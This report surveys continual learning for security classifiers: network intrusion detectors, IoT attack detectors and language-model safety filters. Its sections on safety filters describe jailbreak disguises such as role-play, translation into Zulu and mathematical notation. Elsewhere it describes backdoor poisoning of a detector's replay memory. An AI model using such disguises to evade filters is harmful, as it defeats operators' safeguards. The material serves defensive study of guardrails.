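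### Network attacks, with and without everyday traffic

Intrusion detectors classify network traffic, usually as flows. A flow is the exchange between two addresses over one connection, which software summarises by properties such as packet counts and timing. A strict class-incremental test is especially unrealistic here because it shows the model benign traffic once and then only attacks, while most traffic on a real network is benign every day.

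Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, measured how much it matters whether benign traffic returns in later increments. Their public dataset, CICIDS2017, had 1.1 million usable flows in eight classes, one benign and seven attacks. A transformer, a type of network that weighs each property of a flow in light of the others, learned the classes in four increments. In the class-incremental scenario (CI), each increment had two classes, and benign traffic appeared only in the first. In the class-instance incremental scenario (CII), benign traffic appeared in every increment alongside new attacks. CII is therefore a mixed stream in which benign traffic is the only class that recurs.

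Balanced replay stored a fixed percentage of each class's training flows. The table gives results on all eight classes after the last increment. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the eight classes' F1 scores.

| Method | CI accuracy | CI macro-F1 | CII accuracy | CII macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.0052 | 0.0014 | 0.7707 | 0.3538 |
| EWC | 0.0324 | 0.0353 | 0.7702 | 0.3486 |
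| LwF | 0.0699 | 0.1231 | 0.7827 | 0.5832 |
| iCaRL, 2,000 stored flows | 0.8770 | 0.5448 | 0.9469 | 0.7238 |
| Balanced replay, 1% | 0.9949 | 0.9352 | 0.9980 | 0.9643 |
| Balanced replay, 10% | 0.9994 | 0.9953 | 0.9989 | 0.9960 |
| Joint training | 0.9997 | 0.9979 | 0.9955 | 0.9795 |

Plain fine-tuning seems to fail in the same way in both scenarios, by recognising only the classes in the last increment. The last CI increment contained two attacks, Heartbleed and SSH-Patator, which make up 1,181 of the 227,723 test flows. A model that recognised only those two would have an accuracy of 0.0052, the same as fine-tuning. In CII the last increment also contained benign traffic, and a model that recognised only those three classes would score 0.7711, close to fine-tuning's 0.7707. The CII detector's accuracy is much higher because 77% of the test flows are benign, but its scores are what one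 would expect if it missed nearly all the traffic from the five earlier attacks.

Ariffin and colleagues report an even higher headline figure for fine-tuning in CII, 0.8700, but this is an average over the four increments, so it isn't comparable with the final CI accuracy of 0.0052.

In a second test with three other kinds of network, EWC's average accuracy rose from about 0.15 to 0.89 when benign traffic recurred, but its macro-F1 stayed between roughly 0.32 and 0.37. Replay gained only 0.01 in accuracy because its memory already contained benign flows. Benign traffic that recurs every day keeps a detector from forgetting the benign class, but the detector still needs stored examples of past attacks to remember them.

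### Why 0.9949 and 0.9352 can describe one model

With a 1% budget, balanced replay in the class-incremental setting misclassified only about 1,160 test flows, yet its macro-F1 was almost six points below its accuracy. The 174,421 benign flows dominate accuracy because every flow counts equally, whereas each of the eight classes contributes an eighth of macro-F1, however rare it is.

Heartbleed is the extreme case, with seven training flows and two test flows. If a model classifies all 227,723 test flows correctly except for one Heartbleed flow that it labels as benign, its accuracy is 0.999996. But its recall on Heartbleed is 50%, which gives that class an F1 of 0.67 and lowers the macro-F1 by about four points, to 0.958. A few false Heartbleed alarms would lower the macro-F1 by a similar amount because they reduce precision.

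Except for DoS Hulk, the other attack classes have between 1,100 and 2,059 test flows each, so a few hundred errors among them would also lower macro-F1 noticeably but barely change accuracy. Macro-F1 is unstable for the same reason. When the budget rose from 1% to 5%, accuracy in CI improved to 0.9987 but macro-F1 fell to 0.9283.

Macro-F1 matters to a security team because missing a rare attack can be serious, but two test flows are too few to measure how well a model detects Heartbleed. Reporting the number of flows caught and missed for each attack would be clearer. The small differences between the best methods also mean little, because each result comes from one random seed, and joint training scored 0.9997 in one scenario and 0.9955 in the other, below replay. CICIDS2017 seems easy once a model has examples of every class, so a 1% budget may not be enough on a busier network.

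### When someone tampers with the memory

A replay memory gives attackers a new target because changes to it affect every later update. Ariffin and colleagues tested an attacker who can edit the stored flows but not the model. When they gave every stored flow a wrong label, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053 even with a 1% budget, a drop that a team would notice immediately.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The researchers altered the packet timing in some stored flows and labelled those flows benign, so the model learned to treat that timing as a sign of harmless traffic. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97. In six of nine measurements, at least 95% of the attack flows with that timing passed as benign. The other three gave impossible rates of 150% to 220%, because the calculation failed when few flows had the altered timing or when the same attack was a target twice. The exact success rate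 is uncertain, but the danger seems real. A team that uses replay should restrict who can edit the stored examples and check their labels from time to time.

### Two outputs and 48 kinds of traffic

An intrusion detector whose only outputs are "normal" and "attack" can still forget earlier training, even though it never gains a new output. In *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of small connected devices, such as sensors. They combined four attacks, three ways of carrying out each attack and four network sizes into 48 domains, then trained a detector on one domain after another in four different orders.

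In a blackhole attack, a device attracts its neighbours' traffic and then drops it. In DIS flooding, it swamps the network with control messages. A local-repair attack triggers needless repairs, and a worst-parent attack steers traffic onto poor routes. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) is a relative of EWC that estimates the importance of weights during training instead of afterwards. The average F1 scores after all 48 domains were:

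| Method | Blackhole | DIS flooding | Local repair | Worst parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| EWC | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| SI | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Replay | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Fine-tuning ranked blackhole attacks above normal traffic no better than chance. EWC clearly helped on these attacks, unlike in the CICIDS2017 tests, but it did not help on local repair attacks. LwF and replay of generated traffic mostly performed about the same as fine-tuning or worse.

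Banerjee and colleagues suggest using SI on devices that can't store old traffic, because it forgot little and trained quickly. But training on a new domain raised SI's score on that domain by only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with about 0.31 for replay. A detector that forgets little but can barely learn new attacks would be a poor choice for a network where attacks keep changing.

The study has no joint-training result, so it isn't clear whether replay's 0.64 on blackhole attacks is close to the best possible score. The traffic is also simulated and lacks the noise of a physical network.

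### Ten examples, half of them mislabelled

The tests so far gave the model correct labels, and usually plenty of them. A new attack may come with only a handful of examples, which an automated rule has labelled in a hurry. Zhao, Di Monda and colleagues (2026), in *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels*, studied updates with five to ten labelled flows per new attack and up to half the labels wrong. Their method, NAFN, starts from a network trained on benign traffic and common attacks. In an update with ten flows per new attack, it works as follows:

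1. Train the network on stored flows from the old classes, with distillation from the previous version, and then freeze its features.
2. Average the features of each new attack's ten flows. Recompute the average from the five flows most similar to it, and repeat.
3. Score each flow by its similarity to its own attack's average minus its similarity to the nearest other attack's average, and discard the five lowest.
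4. Replace them with five artificial sets of features, drawn from around the remaining flows and adjusted with statistics from the old classes.
5. Classify incoming traffic by comparing it with the examples of each class.

In the hardest test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a dataset of simulated office traffic, half the labels for the three new attacks were wrong. Filtering raised F1 on those attacks from 35.3% to 87.0%. When all the labels were correct, filtering discarded good examples and lowered F1 on new attacks by up to about 20 points, depending on the dataset and classifier. The filter is therefore worth using only if a team has reason to distrust its labels. Three new attacks have only 30 labels in total, so an analyst might be able to check them by hand, although Zhao and colleagues consider manual relabelling too slow and costly for intrusion detection.

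Zhao and colleagues spread the label errors evenly among the new attacks, which made them easier to filter out. With three new attacks and half the labels wrong, a set of ten flows would typically contain five correct ones and two or three from each of the other attacks. The correct flows are still the largest group, so the average can settle on them. If all five wrong flows came from the same attack, the two groups would be the same size and the filter would have no majority to use. The test also left out benign flows mislabelled as attacks, which may be a common mistake in practice.

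A change of network can do more harm than bad labels. Zhao and colleagues trained a model without the filter on the office traffic and then added attacks from a smart home. Even with correct labels, the model scored 58.9% at separating the new attacks from benign traffic with few false alarms, and guessing would score 50%. NAFN scored 63.5% with half the labels wrong.

### Does the pattern from images hold?

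When new attack classes were added in the class-incremental scenario, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) recovered 3% of the accuracy gap between plain fine-tuning and joint training, while replay with a 1% budget recovered more than 99%. On the handwritten digits, the figures were 1% and 88%.

The match is weaker with fixed outputs. Replay recovered most of the gap on the digits and photographs, but with 200 stored apps it recovered only 3% of the F1 gap on ELSA and 9% on TESSERACT. LwF, which stored no apps, recovered 40% and 12%. The memory was probably too small, since 200 apps are 0.3% of ELSA's training data and have to represent three years of both malware and ordinary software. MADAR came close to joint training with about 7% as many samples as full retraining, and the simple approach from 2022 kept at least 20% of the old data.

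Even with fixed outputs, fine-tuning can perform poorly. It ended about three F1 points below joint training on ELSA, a modest loss like the one on CORe50's New Instances, but it did very badly on blackhole attacks. The difference may come from how often old threats return. Ghiani and colleagues note that a fairly small number of families has dominated Android malware for years, so each three-month increment probably retrains the model on many of them. In the device networks, each domain contains only one attack, carried out in one way. A team whose detector outputs only "malicious" or "benign" should therefore still count the attack types in each increment and replay stored examples of any that are missing.

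## Safety filters for language models

A safety filter, also called a guardrail, is a classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs so that an operator can block content its policy forbids. Most filters are far smaller than the models they protect, which makes frequent retraining practical.

Harmful requests get past a filter for two main reasons. Some disguise a harm the filter was trained to detect, for example with an unusual writing style or a role-play. Researchers call such a disguise a jailbreak if it gets the language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Other requests look ordinary but concern a harm the filter was never trained to detect. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose filter let through requests for gambling advice.

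Training a safety filter to catch disguised requests resembles instance-incremental learning, because the requests involve known kinds of harm in new wording. Training it to block gambling advice for the first time resembles class-incremental learning, because gambling advice is a new kind of harm, except that many filters have no separate output for each kind.

### A new class behind an old output

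A filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" keeps the same two outputs when its policy starts to forbid gambling advice, so the update is instance-incremental by this report's definitions. But "unsafe" covers many different harms, and the filter now has to separate gambling advice from harmless talk about gambling. Its boundary must move because both kinds of request were previously on the safe side.

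If a policy change reclassifies gambling advice as unsafe, stored examples of it may still be labeled "safe". *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system in which staff use keyword and similarity searches to find the stored cases that a policy change may affect, then correct their labels.

An overall score can almost completely hide a filter's failure on a new class. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the requests that the old policy forbids, and gambling advice makes up 2% of all unsafe requests under the new policy. If the filter misses all of the gambling advice, its overall recall falls only to 93.1%. The filter in the study by Ming and colleagues scored between 77% and 94% on six public benchmarks, but only 22% on false claims about which country a territory belongs to. A team should therefore list the harms that the "unsafe" output covers and test each one separately, even if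 the filter never names them.

### Familiar harms in new forms

Jailbreaks change quickly enough that a fixed filter misses more of them within months. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

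Piet and colleagues then retrained a detector every week, using its own predictions as labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, about as good as having people label everything. It worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. They also assume that the correct label for a request never changes. If a new policy forbade gambling advice, for example, a filter trained on its own predictions would still label that advice "safe", and retraining would reinforce the error.

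Detecting disguised insults is another case with fixed outputs. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a text classifier to label messages "toxic" or "non-toxic" while the disguises changed. They trained it on nine kinds of disguise, one after another, including inserted symbols, swapped letters and distracting extra words. They also disguised the non-toxic messages so the classifier couldn't treat every disguise as a sign of toxicity.

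ContiGuard prompts a language model for possible meanings of each message and adds the output to the classifier's input. It also strengthens the features that best separate the two classes, and replays stored examples while keeping their features close to the old model's. The table gives average accuracy over all nine disguises after the last update, across four training orders.

| Method | Final accuracy |
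|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.3% |
| EWC | 79.3% |
| LwF | 72.3% |
| Dual consolidation | 63.0% |
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without the language model's notes | 82.0% |
| Joint training | 85.9% |

Plain fine-tuning ended 7.6 points below joint training, a moderate loss similar to the one on CORe50's New Instances. EWC recovered 14% of that gap, similar to its result on images with fixed labels. ContiGuard scored slightly higher than joint training, but the joint model apparently didn't have the language model's notes that ContiGuard used. Without those notes, ContiGuard scored about four points below joint training, so its small lead doesn't mean that its updates beat full retraining.

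Dual consolidation did worst, although it had beaten replay on four image datasets with changing styles. Kang and colleagues had to adapt it to text, and a better adaptation might score higher. Even so, the image results alone aren't enough reason to choose this method for a text filter.

### AdaptiveGuard and the missing harmless requests

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a filter that updates itself when it encounters an unfamiliar jailbreak. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The filter is a small language model that labels requests "safe" or "unsafe". It flags a request as unfamiliar if the request's features are too far from the averages of both classes, then trains on it. The updates use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

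The researchers made test attacks by rewriting ordinary unsafe requests in ten ways, including codes, role-play and translation into Zulu. The detector caught 95.5% of these, with a precision of 96.8%. AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates, each on one example, to reach its best detection rate on a new type of attack. When one filter learned all ten types one after another, it caught every held-out example of each type.

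However, the filter was tested on each attack type only right after training on it. The result shows that a filter can keep learning new attacks, but not that it still catches the first type after learning the tenth.

To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues tested the filter on 640 unsafe and 314 safe requests in plain language. After training on a single type of attack, LoRA gave a median F1 of 85%, compared with 80% for fine-tuning all the weights. Those figures are less reassuring than they look. If F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class, a filter that blocked every request would score

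2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%.

Full fine-tuning scored between 80.0% and 80.1% after every attack type, so it may have ended up blocking nearly everything. The updates would push the model in that direction because they contained only unsafe examples. LoRA scored only about five points higher, and without a separate false-alarm rate it is hard to tell how many safe requests it blocked.

The test also contains no harmless requests in the new forms. A filter could catch every attack translated into Zulu by blocking all Zulu, which would make the service useless to many people. The test contains no new kinds of harm either, since all ten attacks disguise kinds of requests that the filter already covered.

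Ming and colleagues studied a filter from Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company. Before any updates, the filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. An update reduced the false alarms to 1.7% and raised the detection rate to 97.7%. A test with only harmful requests would have shown almost no improvement.

### How Sangfor updates its filter

Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its filter mainly through a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). The filter labels each conversation as harmful or harmless, sorts harmful ones into ten broad categories, and gives a reason. An update can begin in two ways.

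Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal exercises, research papers and online forums. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable because jailbreaks are so varied.

**A harm that the filter doesn't cover.** Customers report most of these. SESG also looks for them by comparing the meaning of each conversation with the filter's training data. If φ(x) is a list of numbers representing the meaning of conversation x, its novelty score is

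s(x) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))],

summed over the ten nearest training examples x′. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the score is low for a conversation that closely resembles the training data. SESG sets the threshold at the score that 99% of the training examples stay below when it compares each with the others. It groups the conversations above the threshold and shows a group to the security team once it has at least 30 members.

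Even if ordinary traffic looked just like the training data, about 1% of it would pass this threshold, so the system depends heavily on the grouping to separate new harms from odd but harmless conversations. The minimum group size also delays the discovery of rare harms, since one that appears twice a day takes at least 15 days to form a group. Ming and colleagues don't report how many new harms the score found before a customer did.

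People must confirm either kind of threat before training begins. They decide whether a group contains a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise. They then write a description of the threat and its boundary, and attach at least 30 examples. For gambling, the description covers coaching, cheating and encouragement, but not research or warnings. This takes about two hours. Ming and colleagues keep this step partly because it makes the system harder to poison.

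Three language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new jailbreak, SESG works out rewriting rules from examples of the jailbreak and applies them to stored requests, both harmful and harmless. Each request keeps its label, so the filter learns that the new form alone isn't a sign of harm. For a new harm, the models write variations on examples of that harm, along with harmless requests on the same topic. Without the harmless requests, the filter could learn to block every mention of a topic such as gambling.

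SESG checks the labels against the written boundary and runs the current filter on each example eight times. It keeps every example the filter got wrong at least once or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. It keeps a larger share of easy examples for the label the filter already handles better, so that the difficult examples don't bias the filter too far towards the other label. For gambling, this selection gave an F1 of 98.6% with 2,740 examples, compared with 97.3% for all 4,000 examples and 90.1% for the difficult ones alone.

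### Protection against forgetting

Each update starts from the original base model and trains on all the data kept so far. This is joint training on a selected dataset, so it avoids the main cause of forgetting. If an update goes wrong, the team can discard it without affecting the next one.

SESG releases the new version if its F1 is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90%, SESG generates new training data. Otherwise, it tries to correct the filter using the accumulated data and reinforcement learning that penalizes missed harms more than false alarms. After a second failure, people take over. The five-point limit applies to each update separately, so small losses could add up over many updates, although this didn't happen in the six that Ming and colleagues studied.

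### Results for each kind of threat

The six updates dealt with three new jailbreak techniques and three new harms. The table gives F1 on each threat, with AdaptiveGuard for comparison.

| Threat | Before any update | After its own update | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
| Jailbreak: role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
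| Jailbreak: mathematical notation | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| New harm: false territorial claims | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 18.8% |
| New harm: dangerous safety advice | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 70.1% |
| New harm: gambling advice | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 86.4% |

Scores on the new harms started lower than those on the jailbreaks, averaging 45% compared with 72%, but ended slightly higher. No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 points after its own update. On the six public benchmarks, final scores were between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than at the start.

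AdaptiveGuard performed fairly close to SESG on the jailbreaks but failed on false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice. Both look like ordinary text, so its detector never flagged them and the filter never trained on them. The detector did flag some of the gambling requests, so looking for unusual inputs can find some new harms. For the four threats AdaptiveGuard detected, Ming and colleagues gave it all of SESG's generated data, including examples it hadn't flagged.

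The gains in the table are probably somewhat larger than those on ordinary traffic. The test sets include harmful requests the filter had missed and harmless ones it had blocked, which lowers the starting scores. The set for dangerous safety advice has only 184 examples, so its final score of 99.2% corresponds to two errors.

Ming and colleagues also tested the filter on three published attacks similar to the jailbreaks it had learned. F1 ranged from 92.4% to 97.1%, but these test sets contain only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the score. The filter caught between 86% and 94% of those requests.

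From April to June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models couldn't write good training data. An update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process.

These results are good evidence that a filter can learn to detect a new harm using an existing output when the team retrains it on old and new data together. They don't show whether a filter can learn a new named class, because all three new harms fitted into the ten existing categories and Ming and colleagues scored only whether the filter could tell harmful from harmless.

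### When the filter names the harm

Some filters also have to name the kind of harm, for example to send threats of self-harm to trained staff. Adding a category to such a filter is explicitly a class-incremental problem. Llama Guard, a widely used filter, began with six categories, and later versions adopted a different list (*Defensive M2S*, 2026). According to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025), filters trained on a fixed list need retraining or relabelling to take on new categories.

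Until then, a filter may put a new harm in an existing category. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed half the categories from several lists and asked models whether unsafe content fitted any that remained. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general model, tended to force content into the remaining categories, and its F1 score for detecting content that fitted none of them was between 15% and 43%. A filter trained with incomplete lists scored 57% to 68%.

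A filter can also read its policy as text each time it classifies a request. With *SingGuard* (2026), an operator can add a rule without retraining the filter. *LiSA* (2026) uses occasional user reports to improve a filter without changing its weights. Neither approach can overwrite what the weights have learned, but the filter still has to apply an unfamiliar rule correctly.

### A separate expert for each threat

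Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, propose giving each group of threats its own filter, or "expert". Their system, RouteGuard, has five experts, which cover harmful actions by AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads each conversation and sends it to one or more experts, or to none if it seems safe. When a new group of threats appears, the team trains a new expert, freezes the old ones and updates the router.

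The test data, called GuardZoo, has 32,460 conversations and 15 harm categories. In the table, category F1 is the average over the 15 categories and covers only unsafe conversations. The last two rows use conversations from sources that were not in the training data.

| System | Safe/unsafe accuracy | Category F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single filter, by category F1 | 89.0% | 70.5% |
| RouteGuard, largest router | 89.2% | 71.0% |
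| The same experts with a nearest-neighbour router | 71.3% | 48.6% |
| Single filter (Llama Guard 3), new sources | 84.8% | 28.9% |
| RouteGuard, largest router, new sources | 87.1% | 30.4% |

The new sources lowered RouteGuard's safe/unsafe accuracy by only 2 points but its category F1 by more than 40. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, and naming the harm is especially hard here because 35% of unsafe conversations belong to more than one category. Still, a team that saw only the safe/unsafe figure might think the filter had worked well on the new sources. The experts add little on familiar sources, where RouteGuard beats the best single filter by half a point.

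Mo and colleagues tested expansion by introducing the five groups one at a time. Fine-tuning a single filter on each new group lowered its category scores, while RouteGuard preserved its scores better. Freezing the old experts preserves their ability to recognise their own categories.

The router, however, still faces the class-incremental problem. In the formula by Kim and colleagues, the experts supply the probability of the right class within its group, and the router supplies the probability of the right group. Each new expert adds another possible answer for the router, and if the router trained only on the new threats, it would tend to send everything to the new expert. The results in the table also depend heavily on the router, since replacing it lowered category F1 by 22 points even though the experts stayed the same.

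Mo and colleagues deal with this by updating the router on 20% of the data from all the groups so far, old and new, which is a form of replay. They acknowledge that their test therefore doesn't measure learning without old data. The single filters seem to have been trained only on each new group, so part of RouteGuard's advantage may come from replay rather than its separate experts. Giving a single filter the same 20% sample would show how much the experts contribute.

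## Approving an update after release

A team should set the conditions for releasing an updated monitor before it sees any results, because almost every update looks good on some measure. A limit such as "no class may lose more than five points of recall" requires a test set large enough to detect a five-point loss, and many are too small.

### What each kind of update has to show

To approve the spring update, the company needs better results on recent reports, no real loss on a reference set, and few regressions. The reference set consists of older labelled reports that are not used to train any version. The autumn update needs more evidence because better results on reports of stolen accounts can hide worse results on other reports.

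| Evidence | New examples of known classes | A new class |
|---|---|---|
| Recent inputs | Higher accuracy than the old version | High enough recall on the new class, and no loss on old classes |
| Reference set | No loss beyond a set margin | No loss beyond the margin in any old class's recall |
| Regressions | Below a limit | Below a limit, counted on old classes only |
| Confusion between old and new classes | Not applicable | Below a limit for each old class, in both directions |
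| False alarms on ordinary inputs | Part of the reference set | A separate test that includes harmless inputs on the new topic |

Confusion between an old class and a new one matters most when the old class is much more common. Suppose a batch of reports includes 600 billing complaints and 50 reports of stolen accounts. The updated sorter correctly labels 90% of the stolen-account reports but also gives that label to 4% of the billing complaints. The stolen-account queue then receives 45 real cases and 24 billing complaints, so about a third of its reports don't belong there.

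The team should compare each update with both the previous version and the original release, because small losses can add up even when each is within the limit, as could happen under Sangfor's five-point limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, recommends both comparisons in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

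### Can 50 examples show a fall in recall?

Suppose the old sorter's recall on abuse was 96%. The test set has 50 abuse reports, and the updated sorter catches 47 of them, or 94%. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true recall that fits this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.94, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is 90.9% plus or minus 7.1 points, or 83.8% to 97.9%. The interval includes 96%, so the test doesn't show that recall fell from 96%. A sorter whose recall was still 96% would catch 47 or fewer of the 50 items in about 32% of such tests.

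Even a real fall in recall would often go undetected. With 50 examples, the whole interval lies below 96% only if the sorter catches 45 or fewer. That would happen 18% of the time if recall had fallen to 94%, and 57% of the time if it had fallen to 90%.

Failing to detect a fall in recall is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe. A stricter approach is to choose the lowest acceptable recall, say 91%, and release the update only if the whole confidence interval lies above it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A result of 47 out of 50 fails, and so does 49 out of 50, because its interval starts at 89.5%. Only a perfect score passes, and a sorter with 96% recall would get one 13% of the time. With so few examples, the company would reject most good updates.

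### How many examples a check needs

If r is the recall the team expects and f is the lowest it will accept, the number of examples for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = [(1.96√(f(1 − f)) + 0.84√(r(1 − r))) / (r − f)]².

For r = 0.96 and f = 0.91, this is (0.561 + 0.165) / 0.05 = 14.5, and its square is about 210. The table also shows how many examples it takes to detect a real fall, again with an 80% chance of success.

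| Fall from 96% recall | Examples to detect it | Examples to rule it out if recall is still 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,220 | 3,510 |
| 2 points | 850 | 990 |
| 5 points | 160 | 210 |
| 10 points | 50 | 70 |

If abuse makes up 2% of reports, the company would have to label about 10,500 randomly chosen reports to find 210 examples. It may have to accept a wider margin for rare classes, or save abuse reports for the reference set over several months.

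These figures are based on an exact old recall of 96%, but that recall is usually an estimate too. Testing both versions on the same examples reduces the number needed, because only the examples on which their results differ count towards the change. To detect a two-point fall, the team would need about 1,860 examples per version with separate test sets, but only about 780 shared examples if the update breaks 3% of predictions and corrects 1%.

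An 80% chance of passing is also too low when several classes are checked separately. With three old classes, a good update would pass all three checks about half the time. For the five-point margin, about 350 examples per class would raise the chance of passing all three to about 91%.

Repeated testing causes the opposite problem, because a bad update may pass by luck. A sorter with a true recall of 90% has an 11% chance of catching at least 48 of 50 examples. If a team tested 20 such versions and the results were independent, the chance of at least one catching that many would be about 91%. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this kind of bias if they reuse test data. It also recommends that they record and withhold a failed update, and repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the planned change.

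Ordinary inputs are much easier to collect, but limits on false alarms are much tighter. If a filter raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms.

### Running the old and new versions together

Before the new version replaces the old one, the team can run both on live inputs while using only the old version's outputs. This is often called shadow mode. The two versions disagree on every regression and every correction, so the team can concentrate its labelling on the inputs where they disagree.

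Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 600 of 20,000 reports (3%), and staff label a random 300 of those 600. The new version is right on 180, the old one on 90, and neither on 30. The estimated regression rate is then 0.9% of all reports (90/300 of 3%), and the estimated correction rate is 1.8% (180/300 of 3%). Accuracy has therefore risen by about 0.9 points, and staff have read 300 reports instead of 20,000 to find this out.

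Reading only the reports on which the two model versions disagree works less well for a new class, such as stolen accounts. If both versions label a stolen-account report "billing", nobody reads it. To estimate recall on stolen accounts, the company must also label a random sample of the reports on which the versions agree.

Shadow mode can't show how people react to the new version's decisions, for example by rewording a request that a filter now blocks. In a staged release, the new version makes the actual decisions for a small share of the traffic, such as 1%, and the team increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Rare failures take time to appear. To have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one input in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 inputs. A system with 100,000 inputs a day would have to stay at 1% for about a month to collect that many.

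The team should be able to roll back a faulty update by restoring the previous model along with its thresholds and input processing. Rolling back the spring update only brings back the old version's weaknesses. Rolling back the autumn update also removes the "stolen accounts" output, so those reports return to the billing queue and the staff trained to handle them receive none. The company needs a substitute for that output, such as a keyword rule or human sorting, and should test it beforehand. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, also says that a team can only assume an untested fallback will work.

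### Labels that the monitor influenced

A monitor can damage the training data for its own next update, creating a feedback loop. Suppose a safety filter receives 1,000 harmful requests in a month and blocks 800 of them. Staff read only the blocked requests, and all others enter the training data labeled "safe". The 200 harmful requests that the filter missed are therefore mislabeled, and the next version learns to let such requests through.

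Test data from the same records would hide the problem. The filter caught all 800 requests labeled "harmful", so its recall would appear to be 100% when it is really 80%.

To break the loop, staff have to label some requests that the filter let through. A random 5,000 of the 98,200 unblocked requests would contain about ten harmful ones, which suggests about 200 misses overall. But with only ten cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from roughly 69% to 89%. Staff can find more misses by reading more of the requests that scored just below the threshold, but they then have to correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate recall. Reviewers should also label the test examples without seeing the filter's answer, since they may tend to agree with it.

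The loop is worse for a new class, such as gambling advice after a policy change, because the old model can't supply the right label. In some systems, the model's decision prevents anyone from learning the right label. EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the example of a job-candidate screening tool that receives outcomes only for the candidates it advanced. An employer could advance a few rejected candidates at random to find out how they do. Staff can't test a safety filter this way on requests that might cause serious harm, so they have to judge those requests from the text alone.

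### The EU rules

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as remote biometric identification. The company's report sorter would probably not count as high-risk, and many malware detectors and safety filters may not either.

Under Article 15(4) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures. The article sets no numerical limit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

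Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, in the 2024 wording reproduced on myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* page, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documentation for the initial assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that a system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system.

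The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The part of the Act that contains Article 43 was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, so Article 43(4) probably has little practical effect until the later dates, though this is an interpretation.

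Under the same amendment, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Routine retraining seems less likely to count as such a change than adding an output that gives the system a new purpose, but this too is an interpretation.

### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it seeks approval for medical software. The plan describes specific changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

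The FDA reissued its guidance on predetermined change control plans in August 2025, and that version was still final in September 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but US law provides for the plans and requires changes to stay within the device's intended use.

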